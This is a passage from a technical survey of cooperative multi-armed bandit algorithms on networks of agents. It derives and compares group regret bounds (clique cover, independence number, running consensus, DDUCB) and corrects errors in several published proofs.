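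Suppose ten agents form a star, with a hub linked to nine outer agents, and each agent pulls the worse option of the running example in every round until it has seen 2,303 rewards from it. The hub sees ten rewards per round and stops after 231 rounds. By then each outer agent has seen only 462, and it must get the remaining 1,841 from its own pulls. The group pulls the worse option 18,879 times in total, compared with 2,310 times under full sharing and 23,030 with no links, so the star saves less than a fifth of the exploration even though it connects all the agents.

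Kolla and colleagues analyse such groups under a rule they call UCB-Network. Every agent tries each option once, in the same order, and then runs UCB1 on everything it sees, so N_i^a(t) replaces N_i(t) in the confidence radius. The agents do not need to know the graph. The three-event argument still applies to each agent. Apart from rare failures, agent a pulls a suboptimal option i at most ℓ_i times, minus the neighbours' pulls of i that it sees before it reaches the threshold. *Lean From Thy Neighbor* (2017) bounds the regret of one agent in a network in a similar way, by subtracting Δ_i times the neighbours' pulls from the ordinary UCB bound. Enough pulls by neighbours can therefore reduce an agent's regret from logarithmic to constant. The bound can subtract only the pulls that the agent sees before it reaches its own threshold. The hub of the star eventually sees more than 18,000 pulls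 by its neighbours, and subtracting all of them would make its regret bound negative.

These individual bounds depend on which agents explore. Since this isn't known in advance, a group bound has to hold however the pulls are spread over the graph.

### Dividing the agents into cliques

A clique is a set of agents who all have links to each other, and a single agent counts as a clique too. Divide the group into cliques so that each agent belongs to exactly one. Inside a clique C every member sees every other member's rewards, so for each member a

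N_i^a(t) ≥ Σ_{b in C} n_i^b(t).

Once the members have together made ℓ_i pulls of option i, every member is past the threshold, and the argument for full sharing applies within the clique. Including overshoot, the members pull option i at most ℓ_i − 1 + |C| times before they all stop. Rewards from outside the clique can only raise N_i^a and make a member stop sooner.

Adding up the cliques multiplies ℓ_i − 1 by their number, while the overshoot adds up to M because each agent belongs to one clique. The proof is free to use the division with the fewest cliques, whose size is the clique covering number χ̄(G). This gives

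E[Σ_a n_i^a(T)] ≤ χ̄(G) · 8 ln T / Δ_i² + M + F_i,

where F_i is again the expected number of pulls that agents make beyond their thresholds because an estimate has failed. Multiplying by the gaps gives the bound on regret:

R(T) ≤ χ̄(G) · Σ_i 8 ln T / Δ_i + Σ_i (M + F_i) Δ_i.

The cliques are used only in the proof, and the agents still use every reward they see. A complete graph is one clique, which gives the same bound as full sharing. A circle of ten agents divides into five neighbouring pairs, so its leading term is 5 × 460.5 = 2,303. In a star of ten agents, the hub can pair with only one outer agent and each of the other eight forms its own clique, so there are nine cliques and the leading term is 4,145.

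### The most pulls a graph allows

Kolla and colleagues use an optimisation problem instead of cliques. Suppose each agent stops pulling option i as soon as it has seen ℓ_i rewards from it. The total number of pulls the group makes before everyone has stopped depends on the order in which agents pull, and the problem is to find the largest possible total. Kolla and colleagues list the agents in the order they reach the threshold and record every agent's pull count at each of those moments. The agent that has just reached the threshold must have ℓ_i observations at that moment, and its own pull count must stay fixed afterwards. They write the maximum as C_G · ℓ_i, and C_G replaces the clique covering number in the leading term.

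They solve the problem for four graphs. The last column applies their values to the running example.

| Graph | C_G for M agents | C_G for 10 agents | Leading term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 461 |
| Circle | ⌊M/2⌋ | 5 | 2,303 |
| Star | M − 1 | 9 | 4,145 |
| No links | M | 10 | 4,605 |

(One sentence of the paper swaps the values for the circle and the star, but they are correct in the corollaries.) In the worst case for the star, the hub never pulls the option and each outer agent pulls it ℓ_i times. For large stars, Kolla and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order.

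For ten agents, these values equal the clique covering numbers. They differ on a circle of five agents, which takes at least three cliques to cover, such as two pairs and a single agent. The clique proof therefore gives a factor of 3 and a leading term of 1,382, while the optimisation problem gives a factor of 2 and a leading term of 921.

The five agents are numbered in order around the circle. If agents 1 and 3 each pull the worse option 2,303 times while the others pull the better one, agent 2 sees 4,606 rewards from the worse option, agent 4 sees 2,303 from agent 3, and agent 5 sees 2,303 from agent 1. All five agents have then reached the threshold, after 4,606 pulls of the worse option in total. If all five instead pull it in step, each sees three of its rewards per round and stops after 768 rounds, for a total of 3,840 pulls.

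Whatever order the agents pull in, the total is at most twice the threshold, apart from overshoot. The last agent to pull the option while below the threshold has seen every pull made by itself and its two neighbours, so those three have made at most about ℓ_i pulls in total. The remaining two agents are next to each other on the circle, so they also make at most about ℓ_i pulls between them. The clique proof gives a bound that is larger by a whole threshold because it treats the agent it leaves unpaired as if it had no neighbours.

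#### The answer for any graph

The argument for the five agents extends to every graph, although Kolla and colleagues describe the general problem as analytically complex. We call a pull of option i early if the agent had seen fewer than ℓ_i rewards from that option when it chose.

1. Find the last early pull in the whole run, and let agent a be the one that made it. Before that round agent a had seen at most ℓ_i − 1 rewards, so it and its neighbours had made at most ℓ_i − 1 early pulls between them. They make at most one more each in that round, and nobody makes an early pull afterwards.
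2. Set agent a and its neighbours aside, and repeat the step with the agents that remain.
3. Stop when no agent with an early pull remains.

The procedure sets aside each selected agent's neighbours before it selects the next agent, so no two selected agents are linked. The selected agents therefore form an independent set, and the size of the largest such set in a graph is its independence number, α(G). The procedure thus takes at most α(G) steps, and the group makes at most α(G) · (ℓ_i − 1) + M early pulls, where the M term accounts for overshoot.

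A proof that uses only the threshold cannot give a smaller factor. If the members of a largest independent set each pull the option ℓ_i times first, none of them sees another's pulls, and they make α(G) · ℓ_i pulls in total, which is thus the solution of the optimisation problem. *One More Step Towards Reality* (Madhushani, Dubey and colleagues, 2021) quotes Kolla and colleagues' bound in this form, although the original paper does not mention the independence number.

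A clique contains at most one member of any independent set, so α(G) ≤ χ̄(G), and a bound with the clique covering number χ̄(G) is correct but sometimes loose. Both numbers are hard to compute for large graphs, but the agents never use them, and any division of the graph into cliques gives a valid, if weaker, bound.

#### Dividing by the number of neighbours

If every agent has d neighbours, each pull produces d + 1 observations. This does not imply that M agents who need ℓ_i observations each will make only Mℓ_i / (d + 1) pulls, which would give a factor of 3.33 instead of 5 on the circle of ten agents. Madhushani and Leonard (2020), in *Distributed Bandits*, arrive at the factor M / (d + 1) for graphs in which all agents have the same number of neighbours.

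Their proof has a gap here. It goes from the event that an agent has seen at most ℓ_i rewards to the conclusion that the agent's expected number of observations is at most ℓ_i. But an agent that has stopped pulling an option still sees its neighbours' pulls. If only every second agent on the circle explores, the five explorers make 2,303 pulls each and the other five see 4,606 rewards each, twice the threshold. Total pulls are then five times the threshold. Choosing at random which half explores would make the agents interchangeable, but the expected total would be the same.

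When agents on a circle explore in step, 3.33 is about right. It may describe typical runs of UCB-Network better than 5 does, but this argument does not prove that it is an upper bound.

### The counts that the failure bound has to cover

As under full sharing, the union bound behind F_i has to cover every count an agent might have reached. With d_a neighbours, agent a may have seen up to (d_a + 1)t rewards from an option after t rounds. The chance that either estimate fails after round t is therefore at most 2(d_a + 1)t^(−3), and adding this up over rounds and agents gives

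F_i ≤ 2.4 · Σ_a (d_a + 1) = 2.4 · (M + 2 × number of links).

For ten agents, this part of the bound is 24 pulls with no links, 67 on the star, 72 on the circle and 240 on the complete graph. Each link that lowers the leading term therefore raises this part slightly.

In Appendix A, Kolla and colleagues cover all these counts. Their union runs from d_a + 1 to (d_a + 1)t, not just up to t. As on the complete graph, the largest count is t times the smallest, so the number of blocks in their peeling argument depends only on t. Within a block the neighbourhood size cancels as well. The exponent in Hoeffding's inequality divides the square of the sum's permitted deviation by the count, and that square is itself proportional to the count. With β again as the ratio between neighbouring blocks, the chance of a failure in one direction is at most

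(ln t / ln(1/β) + 1) · t^(−4β).

The additive term is therefore the same on every graph. In the running example it is 27 pulls, or a regret of 5.5, whether the leading term is 461 or 4,605.

Madhushani and colleagues start the blocks at a count of one, so their additive term contains the logarithm of d_a + 1. For the circle of ten, this term allows 358 pulls, or a regret of 72, which is still only about 3% of the leading term.

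The neighbours of agent a base their choices partly on rewards that agent a never sees. This does not cause a problem with independence, because those rewards carry no information about the neighbour's next draw. Kolla and colleagues prove this by showing that each run of the network has the same probability if agent a and its neighbours all draw an option's rewards from one common sequence.

### Messages that cross several links

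Agents can also forward what they receive. Suppose each message carries one agent's choice and reward, takes one round per link, and expires after crossing γ links. A neighbour's reward is then available for the next choice, and a reward from γ links away arrives γ − 1 rounds later than a neighbour's. Dubey and Pentland analyse this protocol for heavy-tailed rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the clique proof needs only two changes.

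First, the proof draws a new graph G_γ, called the power graph, which joins any two agents at most γ links apart, and divides that graph into cliques. Second, it allows for the delay. When a clique's total reaches ℓ_i, its members may need up to γ − 1 more rounds to find out, and each can pull the option once in each of those rounds. Together with the round in which the total reached the threshold, this is at most γ|C| extra pulls per clique, and therefore

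E[Σ_a n_i^a(T)] ≤ χ̄(G_γ) · 8 ln T / Δ_i² + γM + F_i.

The delay appears only in the additive term, since it costs a fixed number of rounds at one point in the run. By contrast, the fall in the clique covering number reduces the leading term. For the circle of ten agents:

| Links a message may cross | Cliques needed | Leading term | Regret from overshoot and delay, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2,303 | 2 |
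| 2 | 4 | 1,842 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,382 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 921 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 461 | 10 |

The procedure with early pulls also carries over, and it gives factors of 3 and 2 for messages that cross two and three links, one lower than the clique count in each case. On the star, every agent is within two links of every other, so it is enough for the hub to forward messages once. The leading term then drops from 4,145 to 461, and the delay adds at most 2 to the regret.

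The concentration step also holds when rewards arrive late. Which rewards have reached an agent by round t depends on distances in the graph and on when the agents pulled, not on the values of rewards still in transit. So for any fixed round, each reward in the agent's average is still a fresh draw given everything that came before it.

Dubey and Pentland's bound has the same shape, with an additive term of 3M + γ · χ̄(G_γ) · (M − 1) pulls per option. They call χ̄ the "clique number", which normally means the size of the largest clique, but the bound needs the smallest number of cliques that cover the graph. For a complete graph of ten agents, the first is 10 and the second is 1. In their decentralised algorithm, each agent ignores messages from outside its own clique, so the agents have to know the division into cliques, and the smaller factor α(G_γ) does not automatically apply to the algorithm.

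#### Random delays

Madhushani and colleagues study messages that each take a random number of rounds, with a bounded delay whose mean is E[τ]. Agents use each reward when it arrives. The leading term keeps the factor χ̄(G), and the cost of the delay is at most one gap for every message in transit when the clique reaches its threshold. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, they bound the number of such messages by

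M · E[τ] + 2 ln T + 2√(M · E[τ] · ln T).

For ten agents and a mean delay of ten rounds, this is 191 pulls, or a regret of 38. The bound on expected regret is at most 2 higher, because the high-probability bound fails with probability at most 1 in 100,000 and the group's regret is then at most 200,000.

The expression contains ln T, so this extra regret is not strictly additive. But ln T is multiplied by 2Δ_i rather than 8/Δ_i, a coefficient a hundred times smaller at a gap of 0.2.

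### Messages that never arrive

Losing a message is worse than receiving it late, if the agents never send its content again. In another model by Madhushani and colleagues, each link works in a given round with probability p, independently of everything else, and each message contains only that round's choice and reward. Apart from the additive term, the factor in front of Σ_i 8 ln T / Δ_i becomes

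M(1 − p) + χ̄(G) · p,

which runs in a straight line from χ̄(G) when every message arrives to M when none does. On the complete graph with half the messages missing, the factor is 5.5 and the leading term is 2,533.

This formula is far too pessimistic for a dense graph. Its proof considers the moment when a clique has pulled the option ℓ_i times in total. By then, each member has seen its own pulls and, on average, a share p of everybody else's. The proof then counts pulls as if each member had to make up its whole shortfall in observations alone, even though members keep seeing each other's pulls while they catch up.

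Counting until the last member has enough observations gives a better bound. Think of each pull in the clique as a coin toss for agent a that comes up heads with probability p, when the message gets through. Agent a needs at most ℓ_i heads, so on average it has enough after at most ℓ_i / p pulls by the clique. The slowest member takes a little longer. The expected number of pulls until all members have enough is at most

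ℓ_i / p + √(|C| · ℓ_i · (1 − p)) / p,

plus |C| for overshoot. With ten agents, a complete graph and p = 1/2, this is 4,606 + 215 + 10 pulls, or a regret of 966 instead of 2,533. The square root grows only like √(ln T), so for long runs the factor is χ̄(G) / p.

Neither bound is always smaller. For ten fully connected agents, χ̄(G) / p is smaller whenever p exceeds 1/9. For ten agents on a circle, Madhushani and colleagues' formula is smaller at every p below 1, because each clique is only a pair and a member that catches up alone loses little.

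Forwarding makes a loss more likely, since a message that crosses γ links survives with probability p^γ if it has only one route. Madhushani and colleagues' bound for this case shows a trade-off between these losses and the gain from larger cliques. On the circle of ten with p = 0.9, dividing the agents into cliques of consecutive neighbours gives a factor of 5.5 if messages cross one link, 4.46 if they cross up to four, and 4.69 if they cross up to five. Allowing the fifth link merges the last two cliques, but the extra losses outweigh that gain.

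#### Sending totals instead of single rewards

A small change to the messages removes most of this extra regret. Each agent can send, for every option, the number of times it has pulled that option so far and the sum of the rewards it received. The next message that gets through then includes the pulls and rewards that the failed messages would have reported.

On the complete graph, once the group has pulled the worse option 2,303 times, every agent knows about all of these pulls as soon as each of the 45 links has worked once more. With p = 1/2, the slowest link takes about seven rounds on average. Ten agents can make at most about 70 pulls in that time, which adds at most about 14 to the leading regret term of 461. Each message now contains 2K numbers instead of a choice and a reward, but a failed link delays information instead of losing it.

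#### Throwing messages away on purpose

More communication does not always help a group whose agents have unequal numbers of neighbours. In simulations by Madhushani and colleagues, regret did not fall steadily as p rose on such graphs. Well-connected agents learn quickly and switch to the best option, so their poorly connected neighbours then hear little about the other options, as happened on the star.

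Their remedy is to have agent a discard each incoming message with probability 1 − p_a, where p_a is the smallest number of neighbours any agent has, divided by the number agent a has. Every agent then keeps about the same number of messages. They report that this lowered group regret in simulations with 50 agents on irregular graphs such as random trees and chains of stars.

Their upper bound points the other way. With discarding, the factor is

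Σ_a (1 − p_a · p) + p · Σ_C (largest p_a in clique C),

and no choice of the p_a makes it smaller than p_a = 1 for everyone. On the star of ten with perfect links, the hub would keep one message in nine, and the factor would rise from 9 to 9.89. The bound covers the worst order of pulls, in which the hub never explores at all, so making the hub explore for longer cannot improve it. The simulations also ran for only 500 rounds with ten options. At their settings each of the nine worse options has a threshold of 418 observations, so a bound based on thresholds has little to say about them.

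### Random graphs in two studies from 2025

Work on random communication graphs has mostly studied groups whose rewards differ between agents, where the aim is to find the option that is best on average across the group. Lost links do more harm there, because an agent that hears from nobody may never find that option, whereas in the running example it would still learn on its own.

Xu and colleagues group the agents into clusters with the same reward distributions, and the probability of a link between two agents depends on whether they are in the same cluster. With a single cluster, their result is the bound with the very large additive term described above, which holds for every link probability p above 0. The leading term does not include p because the agents exchange estimates built from past rewards, so a failed link only delays information.

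With several clusters, the bound on group regret grows in proportion to the number of clusters rather than the number of agents. Links between clusters can be fairly unreliable, because a single working link can pass on a cluster's estimate. Two clusters of five agents have 25 possible links between them. If each link works independently 10% of the time, at least one works in about 93% of rounds.

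Liu and colleagues start from any connected graph and let each of its links work with probability p in each round. They credit Xu and Klabjan (2023) with the first bound for a complete graph with random links. That bound requires p to be high enough to keep the network connected in practically every round, which means at least 0.994 with ten agents, 100,000 rounds and a tolerance of 0.05. Liu and colleagues need no such condition, and their agents do not have to know p because they can estimate it in an opening phase whose length is proportional to ln T.

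Their agents do not follow an upper-confidence rule. Each one keeps pulling whichever surviving option it has pulled least, averages its estimates with those of the neighbours it can reach, and drops an option when another is clearly better. The confidence interval has an additional term for the disagreement that remains between agents. Up to constants, the group regret is at most

Σ_i ln T / Δ_i + M² ln T / (pλ) + K M² ln T / p.

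Here λ is the algebraic connectivity of the underlying graph, an eigenvalue that measures how quickly averaging spreads information. With ten agents, it is 10 for the complete graph and 0.38 for the circle.

In the running example, with p = 1 and the constants dropped, the three terms are 58, 115 and 2,303 for the complete graph and 58, 3,014 and 2,303 for the circle. Halving p doubles the second and third terms. All three terms grow with ln T, so the extra regret from limited communication does not become negligible in a longer run, whereas it does when messages are only delayed. The first term is larger than the third only if the gap is below 0.005.

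## The group bound when agents average their estimates

If agents forward every choice and reward, their messages grow with the size of the group. They can instead keep two running numbers per option and average them with their neighbours' numbers after every round. The messages are then the same size in any network, and each reward still reaches every agent connected to the one that received it. However, an agent no longer knows how many rewards its estimate contains or how much weight each one has. The proof therefore cannot use the observation count N_i^a(t) directly and must first bound the errors that these two unknowns cause.

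### Running consensus

Landgren and colleagues use an averaging method known as running consensus. For each option i, agent a keeps n̂_i^a, its estimate of the group's pulls of that option divided by M, and ŝ_i^a, its estimate of the group's total reward from that option, also divided by M. In each round, the agent does two things:

1. For the option it has just pulled, it adds 1 to n̂_i^a and the new reward to ŝ_i^a.
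2. It exchanges all these numbers with its neighbours and replaces each by a weighted average of its own and theirs.

Agent i estimates the mean of option a as the ratio ŝ_i^a / n̂_i^a. When averaging, the agent gives each neighbour's number a weight of κ/d_max, where d_max is the largest number of neighbours any agent has and κ is a step size of at most 1. It gives the remaining weight to its own number.

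In this example, three agents are in a line, with the middle one linked to both others. Since d_max = 2, setting κ = 2/3 gives every link a weight of 1/3. An outer agent adds 2/3 of its own number to 1/3 of the middle agent's, while the middle agent averages all three equally. The table shows one option, which all three agents pull in round 1 and only agent 3 pulls in round 2.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 (middle) | Agent 3 | Sum |
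|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count n̂ after averaging | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total ŝ after averaging | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Round 2: reward | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Count before averaging | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total before averaging | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Count after averaging | 1 | 4/3 | 5/3 | 4 |
| Total after averaging | 5/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 2 |
| Estimated mean | 0.556 | 0.5 | 0.467 | |

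Averaging leaves the sums unchanged because linked agents give each other the same weight. The group has made four pulls and received two rewards of 1, so the pooled average is 0.5 and the count per agent is 4/3. The middle agent always has both numbers exactly right because it gives every reward a weight of 1/3. Agent 3's second reward needs another round to reach agent 1.

### Two errors that depend on the graph

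Each round of averaging shrinks disagreement between agents by a constant factor. In the line network, the difference between the two outer agents' numbers falls to 2/3 of its previous size each round. A network of M agents has M − 1 independent patterns of disagreement, each with its own factor. These factors, λ_2 to λ_M, are the eigenvalues of the weight matrix other than 1.

The first error is in the count. Landgren and colleagues prove that n̂_i^a is never further than ε_n from the true count per agent, where

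ε_n = √M · Σ_p |λ_p| / (1 − |λ_p|), with p running from 2 to M.

For the line, the factors are 2/3 and 0, so ε_n = √3 · 2 ≈ 3.46. This bound is loose, because the largest error in the line is only 1, which occurs when one outer agent pulls the option in every round and the other never does. In a star of ten agents with a weight of 1/10 on each link, ε_n is 228, but the count cannot be off by more than 8.

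The second error comes from unequal weights. An average that counts some rewards more than others is noisier than a plain average of the same rewards. If w is the weight of a reward in ŝ_i^a, the variance depends on the sum of all the w², and Landgren and colleagues show that

Σ w² ≤ (n̂_i^a + ε_c^a) / M.

If every weight is 1/M, this holds with ε_c^a = 0, and the estimate is as precise as the pooled average. In general, ε_c^a is a sum over pairs of eigenvalues, with coefficients that measure how strongly each pattern of disagreement affects agent a. In the line, ε_c^a is 0 for the middle agent and 2.2 for each outer agent.

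Both errors stay constant as the number of observations grows, which is why the graph can disappear from the leading term. In the running example, the threshold for full sharing is 2,303 pulls. If three agents in a line made those pulls, n̂ would be about 768 for each, and adding 2.2 to it would raise the variance by 0.3%.

### The radius and the quadratic

An agent could include ε_c^a in its confidence radius, but it would have to know the whole graph to compute it. The rule that Landgren and colleagues call coop-UCB2 replaces it with a function f(t) that grows without limit, but more slowly than ln t. In their simulations f(t) = √(ln t). Whatever the graph, f(t) eventually overtakes ε_c^a. The radius is

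C_i^a(t) = σ · √( (2γ/G) · (n̂_i^a + f(t)) · ln t / (M · (n̂_i^a)²) ).

The parameter γ > 1 controls exploration, and G = 1 − η²/16 accounts for the small loss from peeling, where η sets the block width. Agents need to know σ and M, but nothing else about the network. When n̂_i^a is large, M · n̂_i^a is close to the group's pull count and f(t) has little effect, so γ = 4 gives nearly the UCB1 radius for rewards between 0 and 1.

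The three-event argument applies as before. The radius is too wide when Δ_i < 2C_i^a(t). Squaring and rearranging turns this into a quadratic inequality in n̂ (the indices are left out here):

(MGΔ_i² / 8σ²) · n̂² − γ ln t · n̂ − γ f(t) ln t < 0.

The left side stays negative until n̂ reaches the larger root, and from then on the radius is narrow enough. At the end of the run, M times that root is

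(4γσ² ln T / (GΔ_i²)) · (1 + √(1 + MGΔ_i² f(T) / (2γσ² ln T))).

Since √(1 + x) is at most 1 + x/2, this is never more than

8γσ² ln T / (GΔ_i²) + M · f(T).

The first term is the threshold under full sharing, apart from G. The second is the number of extra pulls that result from agents not knowing the graph. In the running example with ten agents, it is 34 pulls, which add 6.8 to the regret. It grows with T, but more slowly than ln T, so strictly it is part of neither the leading term nor the additive term. The proof also adds M · ε_n pulls, because an agent's n̂ can be up to ε_n below the true count per agent, which makes the agent reach the root late.

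### A concentration inequality for weighted rewards

As for a single agent, the number of rewards in an estimate is random, and here the rewards also have different weights. The 2020 proof handles both by extending the argument of Garivier and Moulines. For a reward X with weight w, the factor

exp(βw(X − μ) − σ²β²w²/2)

has an expected value of at most 1. If we fix the round t in which we examine the estimate, each reward's weight depends only on which agent received it and how long ago, and never on its value. The agents also choose before they see the rewards. The product of all these factors therefore has an expected value of at most 1, provided the agents' rewards are independent.

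The terms w(X − μ) add up to ŝ − μn̂, and the bound on Σ w² replaces the other sum. This gives

E[exp(β(ŝ − μn̂) − σ²β²(n̂ + ε_c) / (2M))] ≤ 1,

which has the same form as the single-agent version, with n̂ + ε_c over M in the place of the count. Markov's inequality and peeling over the possible values of n̂ then show that

P(ŝ − μn̂ > δ · √((n̂ + ε_c)/M)) ≤ ⌈ln(t + ε_n) / ln(1 + η)⌉ · exp(−δ²G / (2σ²)).

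With δ = σ√(2γ ln t / G), the last factor is t^(−γ). Once f(t) is at least ε_c^a, the agent's radius is at least as wide as this margin, so the chance of each kind of failure in round t is at most the number of blocks times t^(−γ). The sum of these bounds over all rounds is finite for any γ > 1.

### The theorem and its additive term

Landgren and colleagues conclude that the group's expected pulls of option i are at most M times the root above, plus a term L that does not depend on T. In the limit of long runs and small η, this becomes

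E[Σ_a n_i^a(T)] ≤ (8γσ² / Δ_i² + o(1)) · ln T,

where o(1) stands for something that vanishes as T grows. The limit is the same for every connected graph. With γ = 4 in the running example, the leading term is 461 for the star, compared with 4,145 when agents see only their neighbours' rewards.

The graph is in L, which has three parts:

- M(1 + ε_n) + 1 covers the error in the count, rounding and the opening pulls. The M pulls allowed for the opening are also enough to cover overshoot.
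- The failures add (2M / ln(1 + η)) · (1/(γ − 1)² + γ ln((1 + ε_n)(1 + η))/(γ − 1) + 1).
- For each agent, L includes all the rounds before f(t) reaches ε_c^a. The proof has no control over the estimates in those rounds, so it counts each of them as a mistake.

The last part can be enormous. With f(t) = √(ln t), f(t) reaches ε_c^a after exp((ε_c^a)²) rounds, which is about 126 rounds for an outer agent in the line. For the worst-placed agent in the four-agent network that Landgren and colleagues simulated, ε_c^a is 5.43, and f(t) takes about six trillion rounds to reach it. The theorem is correct for this network, but at any realistic horizon its bound is weaker than the trivial one.

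A larger f fixes this. The theorem allows any increasing function that grows more slowly than ln t, so we can use 6√(ln t), which passes 5.43 in round 3. If these four agents face the two options of the running example, with γ = 4 and η = 0.3, the root allows 2,394 pulls and L adds about 161, which gives a regret bound of 511. The clique argument gives a leading term of 921 on the same network, and for four agents working separately it is 1,842. But choosing the factor of 6 requires knowing roughly how large ε_c^a can be, so in practice the rule needs slightly more information than M.

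### The 2015 version

In the first version of the rule, Landgren and colleagues put ε_c^a itself in the radius. An agent therefore had to know the entire graph, and a badly placed agent had a permanently wider radius. Their bound on the group's pulls of option i was

(average of 1 + ε_c^a over the agents) · 8γσ² ln T / Δ_i² + M · ε_n + Mγ/(γ − 1),

rounded up. The proof treats the random counts as fixed, the mistake that the 2020 inequality corrects. Landgren and colleagues replaced ε_c^a with f(t) in 2016 and gave the same limit for the leading term as the 2020 paper, but kept the fixed-count step.

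The average factor in the four-agent network is 3.51, compared with 4 for four agents that never communicate, so the 2015 bound implies almost no saving from communication. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues show that the factor grows like M² on a circle, so for large circles the bound is weaker than the one for no communication.

This dependence on the graph comes from one loose step in the 2015 proof, which replaces (n̂ + ε_c)/n̂ with 1 + ε_c to avoid the quadratic. The two are equal when n̂ = 1, but at the threshold n̂ is in the hundreds and the original ratio is close to 1. Solving the quadratic with ε_c^a in place of f(t) raises the group's threshold by at most M times the largest ε_c^a, which is 22 pulls in the four-agent network.

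Averaging over agents is also a mistake. Every agent has to reach its own threshold, and by the proof's estimate the worst-placed agent needs a factor of 6.43, so the average of 3.51 is too low. The quadratic also removes this problem, because it makes the differences between agents' thresholds negligible.

Martínez-Rubio and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the concentration step could not be used and proposed another repair. If the radius is proportional to √(6 ln(Mt)) instead of √(2 ln t), a union bound over the possible counts is enough. The repaired bound keeps the factor 1 + ε_c^a but has an extra factor of 2 and ln(MT) instead of ln T.

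Their own rule, DDUCB, attacks the cause of the unequal weights. In running consensus the newest rewards are the worst mixed, because an agent's latest reward is still mostly in its own total. DDUCB holds back new rewards for C rounds while the agents average them, using a faster averaging scheme, and lets them into the estimates only when their weights are nearly equal. The delay costs a fixed amount of regret:

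R(T) < Σ_i 32(1 + 1/11)σ² ln(MT) / Δ_i + (M(6C + 1) + 4) · Σ_i Δ_i,

where C is ln(44M) / √(2 ln(1/|λ_2|)), rounded up, and λ_2 is the factor of the slowest-fading disagreement. For ten agents on a circle with a weight of 1/3 on each link, λ_2 = 0.873 and C = 12. In the running example the two terms are 603 and 147, for a bound of 750, while the clique argument for the circle has a leading term of 2,303. The agents have to know M and an upper limit on |λ_2|, but if they set C too high the bound still holds with the larger C.

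### Does ε_c predict who does well?

Landgren and colleagues tested the 2015 rule on ten options with means between 40 and 95 and normally distributed rewards with σ = 30. Agents 1 to 4 had ε_c^a values of 2.31, 2.31, 0 and 5.43. Averaged over 500 runs, agent 3 had the lowest regret, agents 1 and 2 had nearly the same regret, and agent 4 had the highest, which is the order expected from their ε_c^a values.

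The formula gives these four values for a triangle of agents 1, 2 and 3, with agent 4 linked only to agent 3, if every link has a weight of 1/4. That weight corresponds to κ = d_max/(d_max + 1). The paper prints κ = d_max/(d_max − 1), which would give each link a weight of 1/2. One eigenvalue would then be −1, so one pattern of disagreement would flip sign every round and never fade. The minus sign is presumably a misprint, and the 2020 paper repeats it.

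The next experiment ran 30 simulations on each of 100 connected random graphs of ten agents, in which each pair had a link with probability ln(10)/10, or about 0.23. Agents with a low ε_c^a had much lower regret. The paper attributes the disparity to badly placed agents doing a disproportionate share of the exploring while the others exploit.

The 2015 rule produces part of this ordering by design, since it gives agents with a larger ε_c^a a wider radius, which makes them explore more. The 2020 simulations are a better test because coop-UCB2 uses the same f(t) for every agent. The ordering in a four-agent network again followed ε_c^a, this time across a million runs, and in 100 random graphs regret after 500 rounds rose with ε_c^a. Landgren and colleagues also report that when the options' means were far apart, information centrality, a standard measure, sometimes ranked the agents correctly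 where ε_c^a did not.

### One-way links

Running consensus needs linked agents to give each other equal weights, which is impossible if only one of them can send to the other. In Makridis and Charalambous's method, each agent instead splits its numbers into equal shares, keeps one share and sends one to every agent that listens to it. The sums over the group are again unchanged, but the agents do not end up with equal parts of them.

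Suppose agent 1 sends to agents 2 and 3, agent 2 sends to agent 3, and agent 3 sends to agent 1. In the long run agent 1 holds 3/9 of any sum, agent 2 holds 2/9 and agent 3 holds 4/9. Agent 3's count and total reward are therefore both twice agent 2's, so dividing total reward by count gives both agents the correct average. Makridis and Charalambous prove logarithmic regret for each agent under this scheme. Each agent must know M, K and how many other agents it sends to.

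### Rules without global knowledge of the network

All the rules so far use M, and some also use the eigenvalues. *Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits Can Outperform Centralized Upper Confidence Bound Algorithms* (Zhu, Mulle and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule that needs neither. Each agent has to know only how many neighbours it has, d_a, and how many each of those neighbours has, and it sends no raw rewards.

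Each agent keeps an estimate of every option's mean. In each round it averages this estimate with its neighbours' and then adds the change in its own recorded average since the last round. Agents also pass on the highest pull count they have heard of for each option. If an agent's own count for some option is at least K behind that number, it pulls an option on which it has fallen behind. Otherwise it follows an upper-confidence rule with the radius

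(1 + β) · √(3 ln t / ((d_a + 1) · n_i^a(t))),

where β is a small positive constant and n_i^a(t) is the agent's own pull count. The catch-up rule keeps an agent with few observations from spoiling the estimates of the others.

Their theorem limits agent a's regret to

Σ_i 12(1 + β)² ln T / ((d_a + 1)Δ_i)

plus a term that does not depend on T. For small β, one neighbour is enough to bring the coefficient down to 6, below UCB1's 8. An earlier rule by Zhu and Liu had a coefficient of 16/3 on every graph, so additional neighbours did not improve it. On a circle of ten agents in the running example, the new leading term is 230 per agent, or 2,303 for the group, the same as with raw rewards and the clique argument. If the agents do know M, they can use it in place of d_a + 1, which lowers the group's leading term to 691 on any connected graph.

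The theorem's bound can be too small when agents have different numbers of neighbours. In a star of ten agents, each outer agent has d_a + 1 = 2, and its confidence radius does not shrink to the size of the gap until it has pulled the worse option about 1.5 ln T / Δ_i² times. The catch-up rule keeps the hub within a fixed number of pulls of the others, so the hub also pulls the worse option about that many times. But the theorem's bound for the hub is only 1.2 ln T / Δ_i² plus a constant, which is too small when T is large.

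The proof wrongly assumes that once the hub has reached its threshold, the other agents pull the option only by mistake, but their thresholds are five times as high. Using the smallest value of d_a + 1 for every agent repairs the step and makes the star's leading term 3,454 for the group. This error does not affect the theorem if all agents have the same number of neighbours. One of the paper's simulations fits this explanation. When agents in the same network used different values of β, their regrets differed far less than those of separate groups that each used one value, as one would expect if the catch-up rule ties their counts together.

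The part of the bound that does not grow with T is also very large. With the recommended β = 0.01 and ten fully connected agents, the proof controls the weights of the rewards only after about a million pulls of an option, ten times the length of the run. Zhu and colleagues leave a better finite-time analysis to future work. In their simulations, the advantage appears much sooner. With 20 agents on random graphs, five options and 10,000 rounds, the rule had lower regret than single-agent UCB1 for each value of β they tried, from 0.01 to 1.

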